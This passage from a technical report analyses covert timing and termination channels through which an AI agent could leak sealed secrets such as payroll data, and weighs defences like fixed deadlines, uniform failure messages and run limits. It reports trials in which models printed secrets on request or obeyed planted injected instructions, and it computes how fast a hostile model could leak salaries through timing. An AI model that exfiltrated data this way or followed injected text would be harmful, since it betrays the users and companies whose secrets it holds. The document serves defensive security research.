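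Stricter guarantees exist for similar code. ELBA, which uses the Haskell library LIO, can run a second agent inside an LIO block that seals the result. The main program has to wait for that block to end, and this wait can leak information about the secret work. Stefan and colleagues closed this leak by using separate threads. A harness could do the same, but the agent would then have to continue its public work without finding out when the secret work ended or whether it succeeded.

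### Are these leaks too slow to matter?

A designer of one of these systems could reasonably argue that leaks through ordinary output deserve attention first, because a model that can print the payroll can reveal all of it in one step, while timing and termination leaks are slow. If the agent takes ten seconds to write and run each program, and each run reveals one bit, the leak rate is a tenth of a bit per second, which the Orange Book would have accepted in most settings.

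The published tests support this order of priorities. Without sealing, MiniMax M2.5 printed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials where the user simply asked for them or claimed to be entitled to them. Zhou and colleagues also tested ELBA against a worst case, in which any part of the agent that read a planted instruction obeyed it. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks succeeded without rules on information flow, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. Exploiting leaks like these requires no timing measurements, so a company that worked on timing before closing them would be wasting its effort.

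But the same ten-second steps are fast enough to leak small secrets. One exact salary would take 3 minutes 20 seconds, and the salaries of all 500 employees would take about 28 hours. Ten agents working in parallel would leak them all in less than three hours. If the observer can tell 16 finishing times apart, one agent could leak them all in about seven hours. Odersky and colleagues expect businesses to run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, so a leak that needs many steps may not stand out.

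Closing the open leaks also leaves a hostile model with only other methods to try. In the trials, researchers recorded attempts to print secrets, the easiest method and one that often worked when the data was unsealed. They didn't look for other signals, so the trials can't show how a capable model would behave if it knew that printing was impossible.

The harness receives the source code of every program before running it, an advantage the company didn't have with some outside services, so someone could look for suspicious pauses. But people are poor at checking large amounts of code. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, and pay less attention as the requests pile up. A pause is also easy to mistake for inefficient code, which language models can write unintentionally.

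The speed argument therefore supports sealing the output first, but it only weakly supports ignoring the remaining leaks if the secrets are short and the agent can run as many programs as it likes.

### Defences and their cost to the agent

The defences that worked on people's code would also work on an agent's code, because they control what information leaves the run, regardless of who wrote the program. But agents improve their programs by looking at results, errors and running times, and each defence removes some of that feedback.

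| Defence | What the agent loses | Tests with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Return every result at a fixed time | Quick answers, and any sign that its code is slow | None in these papers; AgenticOS only proposes fixed time windows |
| Make every failure look like a success | The reason a program failed on real data | Partial: TACIT can seal failures, but its trials checked only for secret text |
| Limit the number of runs on each secret | Chances to correct mistakes | Partial: LACUNA ran with limits, intended to control costs |
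| Keep results from the model | The ability to plan around what it found | TACIT hid the contents, but not the fact that a run had finished |

**Fixed-time return** would stop the model's host from learning anything by timing a run, provided that the harness stops late programs and answers on schedule. In the earlier example, a 5-second deadline for each employee made the payroll take over 40 minutes, so an agent that needed five attempts would take almost three and a half hours. Here the results stay sealed, so the company doesn't need to hide each employee's time separately and can set one deadline for the whole payroll. The example payroll takes 11.7 seconds in total, so a one-minute deadline leaves plenty of room, and five attempts would take five minutes.

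With the shorter wait, if a program hangs on one salary, everyone after that employee gets the default value, and payroll staff have to run the job again. The deadline also has to be much longer if a local model reads the sealed data, as in LACUNA, because a model's reply time is harder to predict than the time for a few lines of arithmetic. The AgenticOS paper says that fixed windows may make the system slower, but it gives no measurements.

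**Uniform failure** means the model gets the same message whether the program worked, crashed, ran out of memory or reached the deadline. TACIT can already seal the failure, which is the easy part. The harness also has to continue in the same way after every outcome, because an automatic retry would reveal that the program had failed.

This removes less feedback than it seems to, since compiler errors for code written without seeing the secret can still go back to the model, which often needs them. In LACUNA's tests, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the programs that one model wrote for research questions and 22.4% of those it wrote for a simulated shop's customer service. It rejected 89% of a weaker model's programs in another set of customer-service tasks. In ELBA, runs needed only 0.13 retries on average. The agent loses only reports of errors that depend on the data, such as an error caused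 by a date in an unexpected format in one employee's record.

A limit on runs caps the total leak. If the model can see only whether each run finished or timed out, ten runs reveal at most 10 bits. That total covers all 500 employees if the harness reports once per run for the whole payroll, but if it reports after each employee, ten runs could reveal up to 5,000 bits. The limit must also apply to the data rather than to each session, because otherwise the agent could start a new session and get ten more runs.

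A low limit suits work that an agent can do with one program, such as a standard tax calculation, but is much less suited to exploratory work. In LACUNA's simulated shop, an agent made an average of 26.7 tool calls per task, and many depended on earlier answers. An agent investigating why the payroll doesn't balance might run out of attempts before finding the mistake.

**Keeping results from the model** is the only defence here that researchers have tested thoroughly with agents, at least for text. TACIT's scores suggest that agents can manage without seeing sealed contents when a local model can read them instead. Rules that restrict an agent after it has read sensitive or untrusted data can reduce task completion more. On 21 messaging tasks with no attack, ELBA completed 14 to 18 without its rules and 8 to 10 with them. To close the remaining gap in TACIT, the harness would also have to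 hide when a run finished, either by using a fixed deadline or by sending the outcome only to the user and ending the model's part of the task.

The company could recover much of the lost feedback by letting the agent test its program on made-up salaries. The agent could see every result, error and running time from those tests, because they contain no secrets. This resembles secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens tested on JavaScript programs but not with agents. Once the agent had finished the program, the company would allow no further changes and run it once on the real payroll, with the results sealed and the deadline set in advance. LACUNA lets a program request a function from a model once and then reuse it many times, which would suit this arrangement.

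Made-up records won't contain every oddity of the real ones, so the function may still fail for some employees. If the agent needs to know roughly how many, the company could release a noisy count of failures, with a separate deadline for each employee, as Fuzz does for its totals. If the noise averaged about 10, as in the earlier count of high earners, the agent could tell a function that failed on 200 records from one that worked on nearly all of them. Each new count would use up more of the privacy budget.
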